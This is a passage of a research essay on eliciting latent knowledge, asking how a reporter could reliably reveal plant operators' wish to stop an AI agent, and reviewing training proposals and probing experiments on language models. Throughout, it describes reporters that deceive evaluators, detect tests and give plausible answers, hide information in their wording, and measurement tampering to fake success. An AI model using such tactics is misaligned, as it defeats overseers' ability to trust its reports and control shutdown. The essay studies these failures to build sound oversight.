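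The theorem about learnable mistakes also applies to this operator, who knows the facts and misreports them, even though it describes an evaluator who makes a best guess. The proof depends only on what the evaluator's feedback rewards, so a robustly capable agent will be dishonest whether the evaluator is mistaken, embarrassed or lying. As with the glass copies, though, real training may do little to discourage honesty if the manager rarely visits.

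A reporter that had learned to predict this operator's statements could still answer correctly if a stop message got lost on a night when she was alone, but it would fail on nights when the manager was there. She might also be reluctant to press the button on those nights, so using her wish as the trigger would help little when the button was least reliable.

### Private, delayed and confident answers

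Developers could let operators answer in private. If an operator believes her manager will never see her answer, she has less reason to hide her wish. But she might not believe it, especially if her answer could later show that she wanted to stop the agent but didn't. Privacy also wouldn't prevent mistakes she isn't aware of. If the training data include both public and private answers, and the reporter can distinguish them, it may learn to predict each kind separately. Developers would then have to make sure it predicted the private answers in the cases that matter.

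Another option is to ask her the next morning, after the manager has left, but by then she may misremember what she wanted. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high-school students' opinions on bussing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject with a persuasive student who was secretly working for the researchers. Most of those who had supported bussing came to oppose it. They then remembered having opposed it all along, even though the researchers had said they would check the students' recollections.

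An operator who learns in the morning that the water was fine may similarly remember that she was content all night. If the agent can predict how the night will turn out, it can also predict this error, so the delay has replaced one learnable mistake with another. She would do better to write down her answer at the time and seal it until morning, in a form that neither she nor the agent can alter. Her memory could then no longer distort the answer, but worry about who will eventually read it still could.

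Developers could also discard answers that operators are unsure about, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hall and colleagues found that voters who said they were certain of their political views were no better at catching altered answers. Rieznik and colleagues asked about confidence in each answer, which was more informative. When people missed a change, their confidence in the altered answer averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for similar unaltered answers. A confidence filter might therefore remove some bad labels, but it would miss many. It would work even less well for an operator who has said "carry on" in front of her manager so often that she no longer hesitates.

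Discarding unsure answers would also leave the training data with mostly clear cases, in which a direct translator and a simulator are likely to agree. And on nights when an operator hasn't made up her mind, "I'm not sure" is the correct label. If developers discard those nights, the reporter has no examples from which to learn that answer.

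## Do the proposed ways of obtaining a direct translator work for wishes?

Even if every label about the operators' wish were correct, a human simulator could match the labels as well as a direct translator could. To favor the translator, Christiano and colleagues look for training data that a simulator would get wrong, and for penalties, added to the loss, on some feature that simulators have and translators lack. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such penalties.

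Christiano and colleagues test each remedy in a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a plausible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One is enough for the breaker to win, so a remedy that loses might still work on most real systems. The breaker found such a situation for every remedy in the main part of their 2021 report, though some were tentative. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method could survive every challenge.

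### Wishes that an observer would miss

In the vault, a trusted operator can tamper with the camera and then label the result, which penalises a reporter that imitates an onlooker. The equivalent at the plant is a set of nights when an operator wants the agent stopped but hides that wish. She writes her decision in a sealed log, then sends routine messages and does not press the button, so a contractor reading the record would say she is content.

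Suppose developers collect 100 such nights, and the predictor works out her wish on 80 of them. A direct translator gets those 80 right, while a reporter that imitates the contractor gets all 100 wrong. But the reporter could instead simulate an investigator who checks for every sign of a hidden wish that a person could think of. If people could understand all the clues the predictor used, this reporter gets the same 80 nights right, so training doesn't favor the translator over it.

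In the vault, this counterexample is hard to avoid because a human saboteur can only use tricks that a human can think of. Wishes may be different, since an operator doesn't have to infer her own wish from clues. Suppose that on ten of the 80 nights, the only outward sign of her wish is a rhythm in her typing that no psychologist has ever described. Her label is still correct, and the translator matches it, but the investigator doesn't. These nights therefore rule out reporters that reason only from clues people understand, but not a reporter that predicts what she will write in the log. That reporter would match her labels even on nights when she was deceiving herself.

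Such data would also be hard to collect. Developers can have somebody tamper with a camera, but they can't make an operator want something by telling her to. If she only pretends to want the agent stopped, a good predictor may detect that she is acting, and training will penalise the translator for reporting this. Developers would need real wishes, which they could perhaps produce by staging a fault without telling her it was staged.

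A staged fault could also provide labels for W*. In a harmless test, developers could show an operator a false chlorine reading and ask her to record whether she wants the agent stopped. They would then tell her the true reading and ask again. Her first answer is a label for W, and her second is a label for W*. A contractor who had seen only the false reading would probably label W* incorrectly. This method works only for facts that the developers know and can explain to her.

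Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to remove bad labels. Developers could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled. They could also look for the few examples that most influence how the reporter answers confusing questions, and recheck them. At the plant, this might pick out the nights when an operator said "carry on" because her manager was in the room.

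### Giving people better concepts

AI assistants could help people label harder cases. Researchers might train them through debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, or by breaking questions into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this produces honest assistants. They object that training a network may take much less computation than any process that acquires the same knowledge and explains it to people. Training a system to predict how proteins fold, for example, might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that the available computing power could produce, and fail on anything beyond that person's understanding.

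Assistance might help more with wishes than with the physics of a camera. For example, an assistant could show the contractor how rarely the plant calls in engineers at night. For W*, it could explain the relevant facts to an operator and record her reaction. But it would have to choose which facts to explain and in what order, and those choices might influence her reaction.

Imitative generalisation, a more ambitious proposal, searches for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict events best. People then use the improved model to label cases. But the best model may not contain any of the concepts they started with. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe. We could run it and watch ourselves walking around, but we would still have to work out which parts of the code correspond to familiar things.

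An operator already knows her present wish, so she wouldn't need such a model to label it. She might need it for W*, because only the new model may be able to express the facts that would change her mind. Without a translation, nobody can find out how she would react to those facts.

### Penalising size and computing time

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complex reporters, because a direct translator may be simpler than a human simulator. They also consider training a separate reporter for a single question, which suits a shutdown rule that depends only on W. But their Game of Life example shows that a direct translator can become more complex than a human simulator if the predictor describes the world in enough detail.

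Another option is to penalise computing time, since a translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This fails if the predictor is enormous and the reasoning that people would do is easy, because searching 10 trillion variables for the answer might take longer than imitating a person. Developers could look for training questions that are especially hard for a simulator, but some of these, such as what an encrypted message says, would also be too hard for the translator. Christiano and colleagues haven't ruled out a data set that gives the translator a large enough advantage.

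Both penalties work less well when the predictor already models people, as it must to forecast what the plant's staff will do. Suppose a complete model of how people think takes 50,000 lines of code, and instructions for finding the diamond among the predictor's variables take 2,000. If the simulator has to include its own model of people, a complexity penalty favours the translator. But if the predictor already models the contractor, the simulator needs only instructions for finding the contractor's opinion, which might take 500 lines, and the penalty would favour the simulator in the vault example. For W, the translator's instructions for finding the operators' wish might also take about 500 lines, so the penalty would hardly distinguish the two reporters.

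The problem is worse for W*, because the translator has to find the relevant facts, add them to the predictor's model of the operators and work out how the operators would react. These steps take more code and time, while the simulator still only has to look up an opinion.

Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained together with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. Developers could make this harder by choosing labellers who have no role at the plant. The predictor would then not need to forecast the labellers' opinions, though the reporter might still be able to use the predictor's general knowledge of how people think.

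### Penalising the use of late variables

A predictor works out some things before others. For example, it may calculate that a thief has taken the diamond long before it calculates what the last frame of the video will show. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing the reporter for all the computation the predictor needed to produce the variables the reporter uses. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, since it could otherwise read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's calculations.

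Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen may later rip, revealing the theft. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person watching the video would believe.

This penalty looks better suited to wishes than the others. At the plant, the operator forms her wish at 2:10, before she sends a message or anyone presses a button. A translator can answer from what has happened by 2:10, while a simulator has to predict what will appear in the record.

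But Christiano and colleagues' counterexample also applies to wishes. In their version, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet certain. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the resulting reporter may use it.

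Suppose the relay server at the plant fails at 1:50, so that no later message from the operators can reach the contractor. If there is no other sign that the contractor would recognise, a reporter with this shortcut can immediately answer that the operators are content. Twenty minutes later they want the agent stopped, so the answer is wrong on the kind of night for which W seemed a better trigger than the button.

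The penalty could also lead a reporter to rely on a cause of the operators' wishes instead of the wishes themselves. If high chlorine and a wish to stop the agent nearly always go together in training, the reporter with the lowest penalty may use the chlorine level itself. On the night of the forged dashboard, it would wrongly report that the operators want the agent stopped. To prevent this, developers would need training examples in which operators were mistaken about the chlorine or had other reasons for letting the agent run.

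There may be no early variable to use for W*. The operators haven't learned the truth, so the predictor doesn't need to work out how they would have reacted to it. An honest reporter has to do that extra computation, whereas the contractor's verdict is settled as soon as the forgery succeeds.

### Tying a reporter to one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether a diamond is in the room by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, and the same comparison would give nonsense with a different predictor. A human simulator that reads only the video and actions works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters that work with many predictors.

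A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising what its predictor should look like. Before each question, it quickly checks whether the predictor matches, then answers as a human would if it does and gives a nonsense answer if it doesn't. Memorising a complicated predictor would make the reporter more complex, but some very large predictors are simple to describe. For example, a predictor that simulates physics may apply the same few laws to every atom.

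A predictor that knows a lot about human psychology can't be that simple. Christiano and colleagues still doubt that this would help, because a simulator captures the predictor's knowledge of how people answer questions just as well as a translator does. A further problem at the plant is that the penalty favors neither a reporter that looks up what the contractor thinks nor one that looks up what the operators want, because both rely equally on the details of one predictor.

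### Comparing answers across cases

A reporter's answers might look reasonable one at a time but strange together. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault's actions have a feature, X, that looks harmless but often leads to tampering. When X is present, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault protects the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know what X does, and they give each of these outcomes a 1% chance.

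In the half of cases where the diamond looks safe, a simulator attributes this to tampering about half the time and to a successful defence the other half, so it reports each in about 25% of all cases. It almost never reports both, though the two would occur together about 6% of the time if they were independent. The direct translator's answers don't show this pattern. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers look like competing explanations for the same video.

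A simpler check is possible for wishes. Suppose the predictor forecasts the same night twice, once with a working relay and once with a broken one. Whether the relay works can't affect what the operator wanted before she sent her message, so a direct translator should give the same answer about her wish at 2:10 both times. A reporter that imitates the contractor will report that she wants the agent stopped in the forecast where her message arrives, but not in the other.

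Answers about W and W* can also be checked against each other. If a forged dashboard is the only thing that has misled the operators one night, the answer about W* that night should match the answer about W on an otherwise identical night with an accurate dashboard. The contractor's verdicts won't match, because the contractor trusts the forged dashboard too.

A bad reporter could learn to pass such checks, for example by imitating somebody who reads the operators' messages before they reach the relay. Its answers would no longer depend on the relay, but would still be wrong when an operator told her colleagues to carry on while privately wanting to stop. More generally, Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter can always find answers that look consistent to people, and that doing so may take less computation than translating from a very large predictor. They call their argument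 far from watertight, and consider these checks one of the more promising ways to give a translator the advantage.

### What the prize competition added

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its 2022 competition. It gave prizes to 32 that overcame the counterexamples it had already listed, but it found further problems with the winning proposals.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is happening, even when the camera shows the same thing. A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. If a contractor thinks there is an 8% chance that the operators want the agent stopped on a quiet night, the reporter answers yes on an arbitrary 8% of quiet nights, regardless of what the operators want.

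A more sophisticated version rewards answers that help a second AI system, for example by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. The reporter might then encode information in its answers by varying its wording or inventing details about things that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It could also use claims about the operators' private wishes, unless the operators had recorded them. Claims about how the operators would have reacted to facts they never learned would be even more useful, since there would be nothing to check them against.

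Another proposal penalises abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers about the ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same, but the simulator suddenly stops reporting a theft. The Alignment Research Center objects that the predictor's internal state might not change smoothly either. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Wishes can also change abruptly, since an operator may want to stop the agent when the chlorine is just above the limit and be content when it is just below. The contractor's verdict would stay the same as long as the inbox was empty, so the penalty could favour the simulator.

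Several entrants suggested limiting how much of the predictor's state the reporter can use, or compressing that state so that it no longer reveals what people will see. But as with late variables, the reporter may need less information to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true. The best way to compress the state might be to simulate a person and keep only that person's conclusions. Compression is also poorly suited to wishes, because an operator's wishes are strong evidence about what she will say and do, so a compressed state that reveals them will also help to predict the record.

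A test that changes the predictor's state looks more useful. Someone picks a question, such as whether the operators want the agent stopped, and makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from no to yes. The predictor then recalculates everything that follows, and people judge whether the new answers make sense. If the reporter reads the operators' wish, the operators should now be more likely to press the button, but the earlier chlorine level should stay the same. If the reporter reads the contractor's opinion, the contractor might telephone the plant, but the operators would have no new reason to act.

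The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that detects the test. It checks a particular part of the predictor's state and, if someone has altered that part, decodes the alteration to find which answer to change. It then gives whatever answers a person would find plausible. Altering this part is the smallest change that works, so the test never alters the variable for the wish.

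Developers could also train reporters for a series of increasingly powerful predictors, hoping that an honest reporter would need only small updates to stay honest. This could fail when a predictor starts forecasting in a completely new way. For example, it might begin by modelling each operator and later learn to forecast messages directly from statistical patterns. If adding a simulator for the new method is easier than adding a translator, the reporter could end up honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

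One proposal is to make honesty useful for prediction. The predictor must hand part of its work to a model of human reasoning, so it benefits from describing the situation in terms that the human model understands. Since people are good at thinking about other people, an honest description of an operator's evening might help. But the predictor could get more help by lying. The Alignment Research Center imagines it describing a world with an important computer in the corner, so that the human model spends its time working out what the computer will calculate. The predictor could also describe what imaginary extra cameras would show, which would usually be informative but would mislead people whenever those cameras would be fooled.

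Other entrants proposed training the reporter in simulated worlds, where developers know all the facts. This has some appeal for wishes, because a programmer can decide what a simulated operator wants. However, the reporter might learn to translate the agent's beliefs about simulated people and still imitate human judgement when asked about real ones.

If they had to act without a solution, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. In the vault, a simulator that is wrong usually reports that all is well, so even one warning deserves attention. For W, a simulator can be wrong in either direction. If an intruder presses the stop button, a direct translator may say the operators are content, while a simulator says they want the agent stopped. If a yes from any reporter were enough to stop the agent, the intruder could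 stop it, just as with an ordinary button.

### Asking for a better evaluator

Another family of proposals trains the reporter on labels from increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it will generalise to giving the answers of an evaluator who is always right. The Alignment Research Center worries that the reporter will instead learn to imitate an evaluator only somewhat better than those in the training data. Developers can tell the reporter how careful each evaluator was, but when they ask for a perfect evaluator's answers, it may treat the request as a mistake or guess at what could have led to such a request.

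Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried something similar with small language models. They added a description of the evaluator to each training example, then asked the trained model to answer for a better evaluator than any described in training. In one experiment, the model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Training gave it some reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and each description specified how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When told that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, models trained with descriptions accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

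In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted responses, each labelled with its slant. Asking the trained model for an unbiased response raised its even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model, which had not been trained on the slanted data, scored 82.0%.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than ELK. In the addition experiment, rejecting a wrong answer already got more reward than accepting it when the evaluator was only moderately easy to sway, so the model had encountered conditions that favored correct answers and only had to extend the pattern. The original models could also already recognize simple sums and balanced responses, and people could check both.

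At the plant, developers could mark each label as coming from a contractor, an operator in front of her manager, or an operator answering in private. They would then ask the reporter for the answer that an operator would give if she knew what she wanted and had no reason to hide it. Such an operator would differ only slightly from those who answered in private, so this might work for W. For W*, they would have to ask for the answer of an operator who knew everything relevant that the agent knew, and the training data would contain no labels from anyone like that.

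### Looking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, instead proposes asking why the predictor expects a diamond to appear on camera. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce this expectation on a set of examples without tampering, then check whether the same explanation applies in a new case. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture looks the same, but the usual explanation, that a stable object stayed where it was, no longer applies.

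In practice there may be many explanations, and researchers may not know which ones involve tampering. They only need to know that tampering is rare in the training data, say below 1%. Any set of explanations that covers at least 99% of the data could then be the complete set of those that don't involve tampering. If even one of these sets doesn't account for a new case, the method treats the case as suspicious.

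At the plant, the event to explain would be a quiet night, meaning one with no stop signal. Suppose that in the training data, 97% of quiet nights occur because the chlorine is normal and the operators are content, 2.5% because the operators are letting a planned test finish, and 0.5% because a message was lost. The first two explanations cover 99.5% of quiet nights, so they could be the complete set of good explanations. A night that is quiet because of a lost message fits neither, so the method flags it without anyone having to identify a variable for the operators' wish.

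This might even reveal that somebody has deceived the operators. On the night of the forged dashboard, they are content, but not because the chlorine is normal. If the explanation goes back as far as the chlorine, the method would flag this night too, whereas an honest answer about W would not. The flag would be a warning rather than an answer about W*, because it wouldn't show how the operators would react to the truth.

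The method can also raise false alarms. If the vault's training data contain no attempted thefts, a new way of stopping a thief looks as unusual as tampering. The method could also flag a case where the plant's operators are content for a good reason that had never come up before, such as a new method of treating the water.

The Alignment Research Center suggests using two sensors to reduce this problem. A safe diamond explains both the camera picture and the reading from a pressure plate under the diamond, whether there was no thief or the vault stopped one. Researchers could trace the picture and the reading back to look for the point where their causes meet. An operator's wish is a similar shared cause, because it can lead to both a message and a call to the engineers. Tracing these effects back to the wish could help to distinguish it from them, but only when the training data contain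 enough of them.

Nobody yet has a general way to find such explanations in large neural networks. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's executive director, describes a plan to find them automatically, use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then design a better loss function. The plan assumes that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network to behave that way. The director thinks this assumption is less likely than not to be true, and gives the most ambitious version of the plan about a 10% chance of succeeding before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

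### The proposals compared

In this table, "fails" means that someone has described a plausible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The verdicts for W and W* apply the same standard to the plant.

| Proposal | Diamond | W | W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who acts also labels | Fails against the best reasoning in human concepts | Stronger, but a reporter can predict the private label | Possible if developers can tell operators the facts |
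| AI-assisted labelling | Fails on facts too costly to explain | May help more, since people understand wishes | Helps with simple facts; assistants may influence the answer |
| Imitative generalisation | Fails if familiar concepts disappear | Not needed for an operator's own present wish | Fails if nobody can explain the facts to her |
| Penalty on complexity | Fails with a very detailed predictor | Weak, since the predictor already models people | Likely to favour the simulator |
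| Penalty on computing time | Fails if human reasoning is cheap to imitate | Weak for the same reason | Likely to favour the simulator |
| Penalty on late variables | Fails when the reporter can stop early | Promising, but fails if the relay breaks first | Poor, since there may be no early variable |
| Penalty on working with many predictors | Fails if the predictor is simple to describe | Weak, since looking up an opinion also passes | Weak |
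| Consistency across cases | Unsettled; a reporter may learn to pass | Useful checks, with the same doubt | Can be checked against W, with the same doubt |
| Reward for varied or useful answers | Fails through randomising or codes | Fails where there are no private labels | Fails more easily, with little to check |
| Penalty on abrupt changes | Fails if the predictor's state is not smooth | Worse, since wishes can change abruptly | Worse |
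| Limiting or compressing the predictor's state | Fails if human beliefs need less information | Worse, since wishes help to predict the record | Fails |
| Changing the predictor's state | Fails if the reporter can detect the test | A good test of what a wish causes, with the same flaw | Hard to apply to a reaction that never happened |
| A series of reporters | Fails when a new way of predicting appears | Fails | Fails |
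| Handing work to a human model | Fails if misleading descriptions are more useful | Fails, though people reason well about wishes | Fails |
| Training in simulated worlds | May not carry over to reality | Gives exact labels, with the same doubt | Gives exact labels, with the same doubt |
| Asking for a better evaluator | May stop short of a perfect one | Plausible with private labels | A much larger leap |
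| Looking for the normal reason | Open, since nobody can yet find the explanations | Could flag a lost message | Could flag deception, but not predict the reaction |

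## What have experiments shown about reading beliefs out of language models?

All these proposals assume that the predictor has beliefs a reporter could find. Researchers have looked for such beliefs in language models, which underlie most of today's AI agents. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate one thing, such as whether a statement is true. It is a very simple reporter, with the language model as its predictor.

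### Probes for truth

People usually train probes on labelled examples, so a probe can learn the labeller's mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no", and trained a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the answer was true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two versions, the probe's loss on each question is:

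(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is 0, and it keeps the probe from giving every answer a probability of 50%. Over ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. A prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but didn't lower the probe's accuracy.

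However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can fit this formula with zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, not just truth. For example, a probe could output 1 when a contractor would say yes and 0 when the contractor would say no. Its probabilities would always add up to 1, and none would be near 0.5.

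Farquhar and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They took film reviews and added a sentence saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, choosing her opinion at random. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copied. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review was positive. In another experiment the prompt only implied her opinion, and almost half of the probes trained on one model with Burns and colleagues' method still learned it. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

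The method therefore can't separate a belief about the operators' wish from a prediction of the contractor's verdict, because both are equally consistent.

### When the record is wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests that are closer to the vault. Each example comes with several measurements of whether something good has happened. In the easy examples the measurements always match the truth, but in the harder ones something may have tampered with them. Developers train a detector without knowing which of the harder examples are fakes, then check how well it separates real successes from fake ones. One of the four data sets recreates the vault in code, where a robber may remove the diamond and another piece of code may corrupt the checks for it.

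Another data set contains stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit. The measurements are what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions, and the truth is whether the money is in the account. GPT-4 supplied both, so the researchers had separate labels for a judge's verdict and for whether the money was really there.

A probe trained on the true labels could tell real profits from fake ones almost perfectly, so the information was present in the model. Without those labels, the best methods beat simple baselines but were far less accurate than this probe. Some probes trained only on easy examples did worse than chance on harder ones, because the feature they had learned indicated the opposite answer there. This design can separate a fact from a verdict, but the fact is a bank balance, and the task doesn't require working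 out what another person wants.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated a model's knowledge from the answers it gives for a persona. They trained 96 models, each on one of twelve data sets, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the truth, so a probe could have learned to track either. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ.

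Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The floor was the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling was the score of one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

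These results are good for honest reporting, but they depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues also trained anomaly detectors only on Alice's easy questions. The best of these distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, which gives some support to looking for departures from the normal reason.

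Four of the data sets ask about the persona's opinion, as in "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?" Taken literally, the question is about Bob, so his mistaken answer is the correct one. The researchers instead gave the probes credit for reporting whether the city really was the capital. A reporter on the operators' wish would have to report somebody's state of mind. The experiment also has no judge who forms a view of what Bob thinks, so it can't distinguish a belief about a wish from a prediction of a judge's answer.

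### Reporters that answer in words

A probe can answer only the question it was built for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. This is much closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. The training used about a million examples of three kinds:

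- questions about instructions that the other model had received, such as what tone to adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive
- exercises in predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations

The researchers tested the oracles on models that other people had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word but never stated it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside a model. On models that followed secret coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. A third group had learned their user's gender and were trained to deny knowing it. An oracle trained on only the first kind of example identified the gender 91% of the time with its best training setting, but 65% with the next best.

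But an oracle might get its answers in the wrong way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that such a reporter may reconstruct the text the model was reading and infer an answer from that. It would then resemble a human simulator. In the case of the lost message at the plant, this reporter might reconstruct the staff rota and correctly answer that the operators want the agent stopped, without using the predictor's 63%.

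Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that rules this out. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, including each person's favourite food, drink and sport. They gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name, so it could not infer the answer from the text. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

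The oracles' low scores may be partly because the information was not firmly represented in the activations. The models that had read the biographies could answer over 80% of open questions about them, but did little better than chance when the same questions were rephrased as yes or no.

A favourite food is at least a preference, so this is some evidence that a reporter can learn from the model itself what a person likes. But the model memorised that preference as a fixed fact, and nobody in the experiment disagrees about it, so a reporter that gave a well-read judge's answer would score just as well. The oracles also often guess wrong, and their training did not teach them to express uncertainty, which matters if the operators need to know whether the answer is 3% or 45%.

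*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to reading desires. One copy of a model processed dialogues in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. A second copy received the first one's activations from a single layer and was used to predict how much each person wanted each item. It got the first negotiator's desires right 41% of the time with activations from layer 2 of a Llama 3 model, but only 5% of the time with activations from layer 20.

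Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers encode what people believe, want and intend. But early layers have done little more than take in the words, so the second copy may have recovered the dialogue and worked out the desires itself, as a reporter that reconstructs text would. Accuracy was already 37% at layer 0, the very start of the network, which fits this explanation. The experiment also has only one set of labels for each desire, so it can't show whether the second copy reported what the negotiator wanted or what somebody reading the transcript would conclude.

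### Whose belief is it?

The evidence that models distinguish between different people's views is better when those views are beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. If she doesn't, she believes the false statement that the pitcher contains oat milk.

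The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether each statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. Each probe read a single attention head, a component that moves information between words. Probes on many heads in the model, Mistral-7B, could predict what was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right over 80% of the time. The researchers then showed that the model's answers depended on this information by altering the activations along directions that the probes had found. With the best setting, the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%.

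*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar signals in a model that processes video. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models represent other people's beliefs more reliably. But these representations change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while representations of reality are fairly stable. A reporter may therefore be less dependable about what the operators think than about the chlorine.

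Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a person's belief separate from reality. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another and watched how the answer changed. One part held a colour. Changing it affected answers about reality roughly 90% as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so it didn't determine which of the two the colour belonged to. Another part, at the end of the question, selected between Anna's belief and reality. Changing it switched the answer from one to the other in every test, without bringing over the other prompt's colour. In one model, removing the part that selects beliefs reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

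Models could also infer beliefs that the text didn't state. When the text mentioned only which of two painters a character had seen, changing which one she saw changed the answer about her belief in about 99% of cases.

If wishes work in the same way, a reporter at the plant could find "stop" in the activations without identifying who wants it. An ordinary probe might not reveal this problem, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. In one model, a probe on the activations at the colour word could identify with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality, even though the model made its selection elsewhere.

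The contractor's verdict is a belief about someone else's wish, so it resembles "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue". Steele and colleagues found that one model handled such nested beliefs with the same store of colours but a separate selector. If models also select the contractor's verdict and the operators' wish separately, a reporter might be able to learn which to read. The result is preliminary, and all the internal tests used fairly small models and very simple sentences. These tests can distinguish a belief from reality, but they didn't involve wishes or anyone judging them.

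### What a model's answers can show

Another approach checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, without using its activations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game with hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely something was and thirteen to ask for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at certain odds.

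They then tested whether a single number, z, could explain all sixteen answers. If z is the model's degree of belief, the probability p that it chooses a given action should follow

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

where α and β depend on the prompt and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For the most capable models, this predicted answers to prompts that the researchers had held back. It ranked pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time.

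The simplest measure of the belief, a single stated probability, worked well. In the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder count only performance above chance, which is 50% when ranking pairs. With invented numbers, if all the other answers rank 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranks 87%, the share is 37/40, or about 93%.

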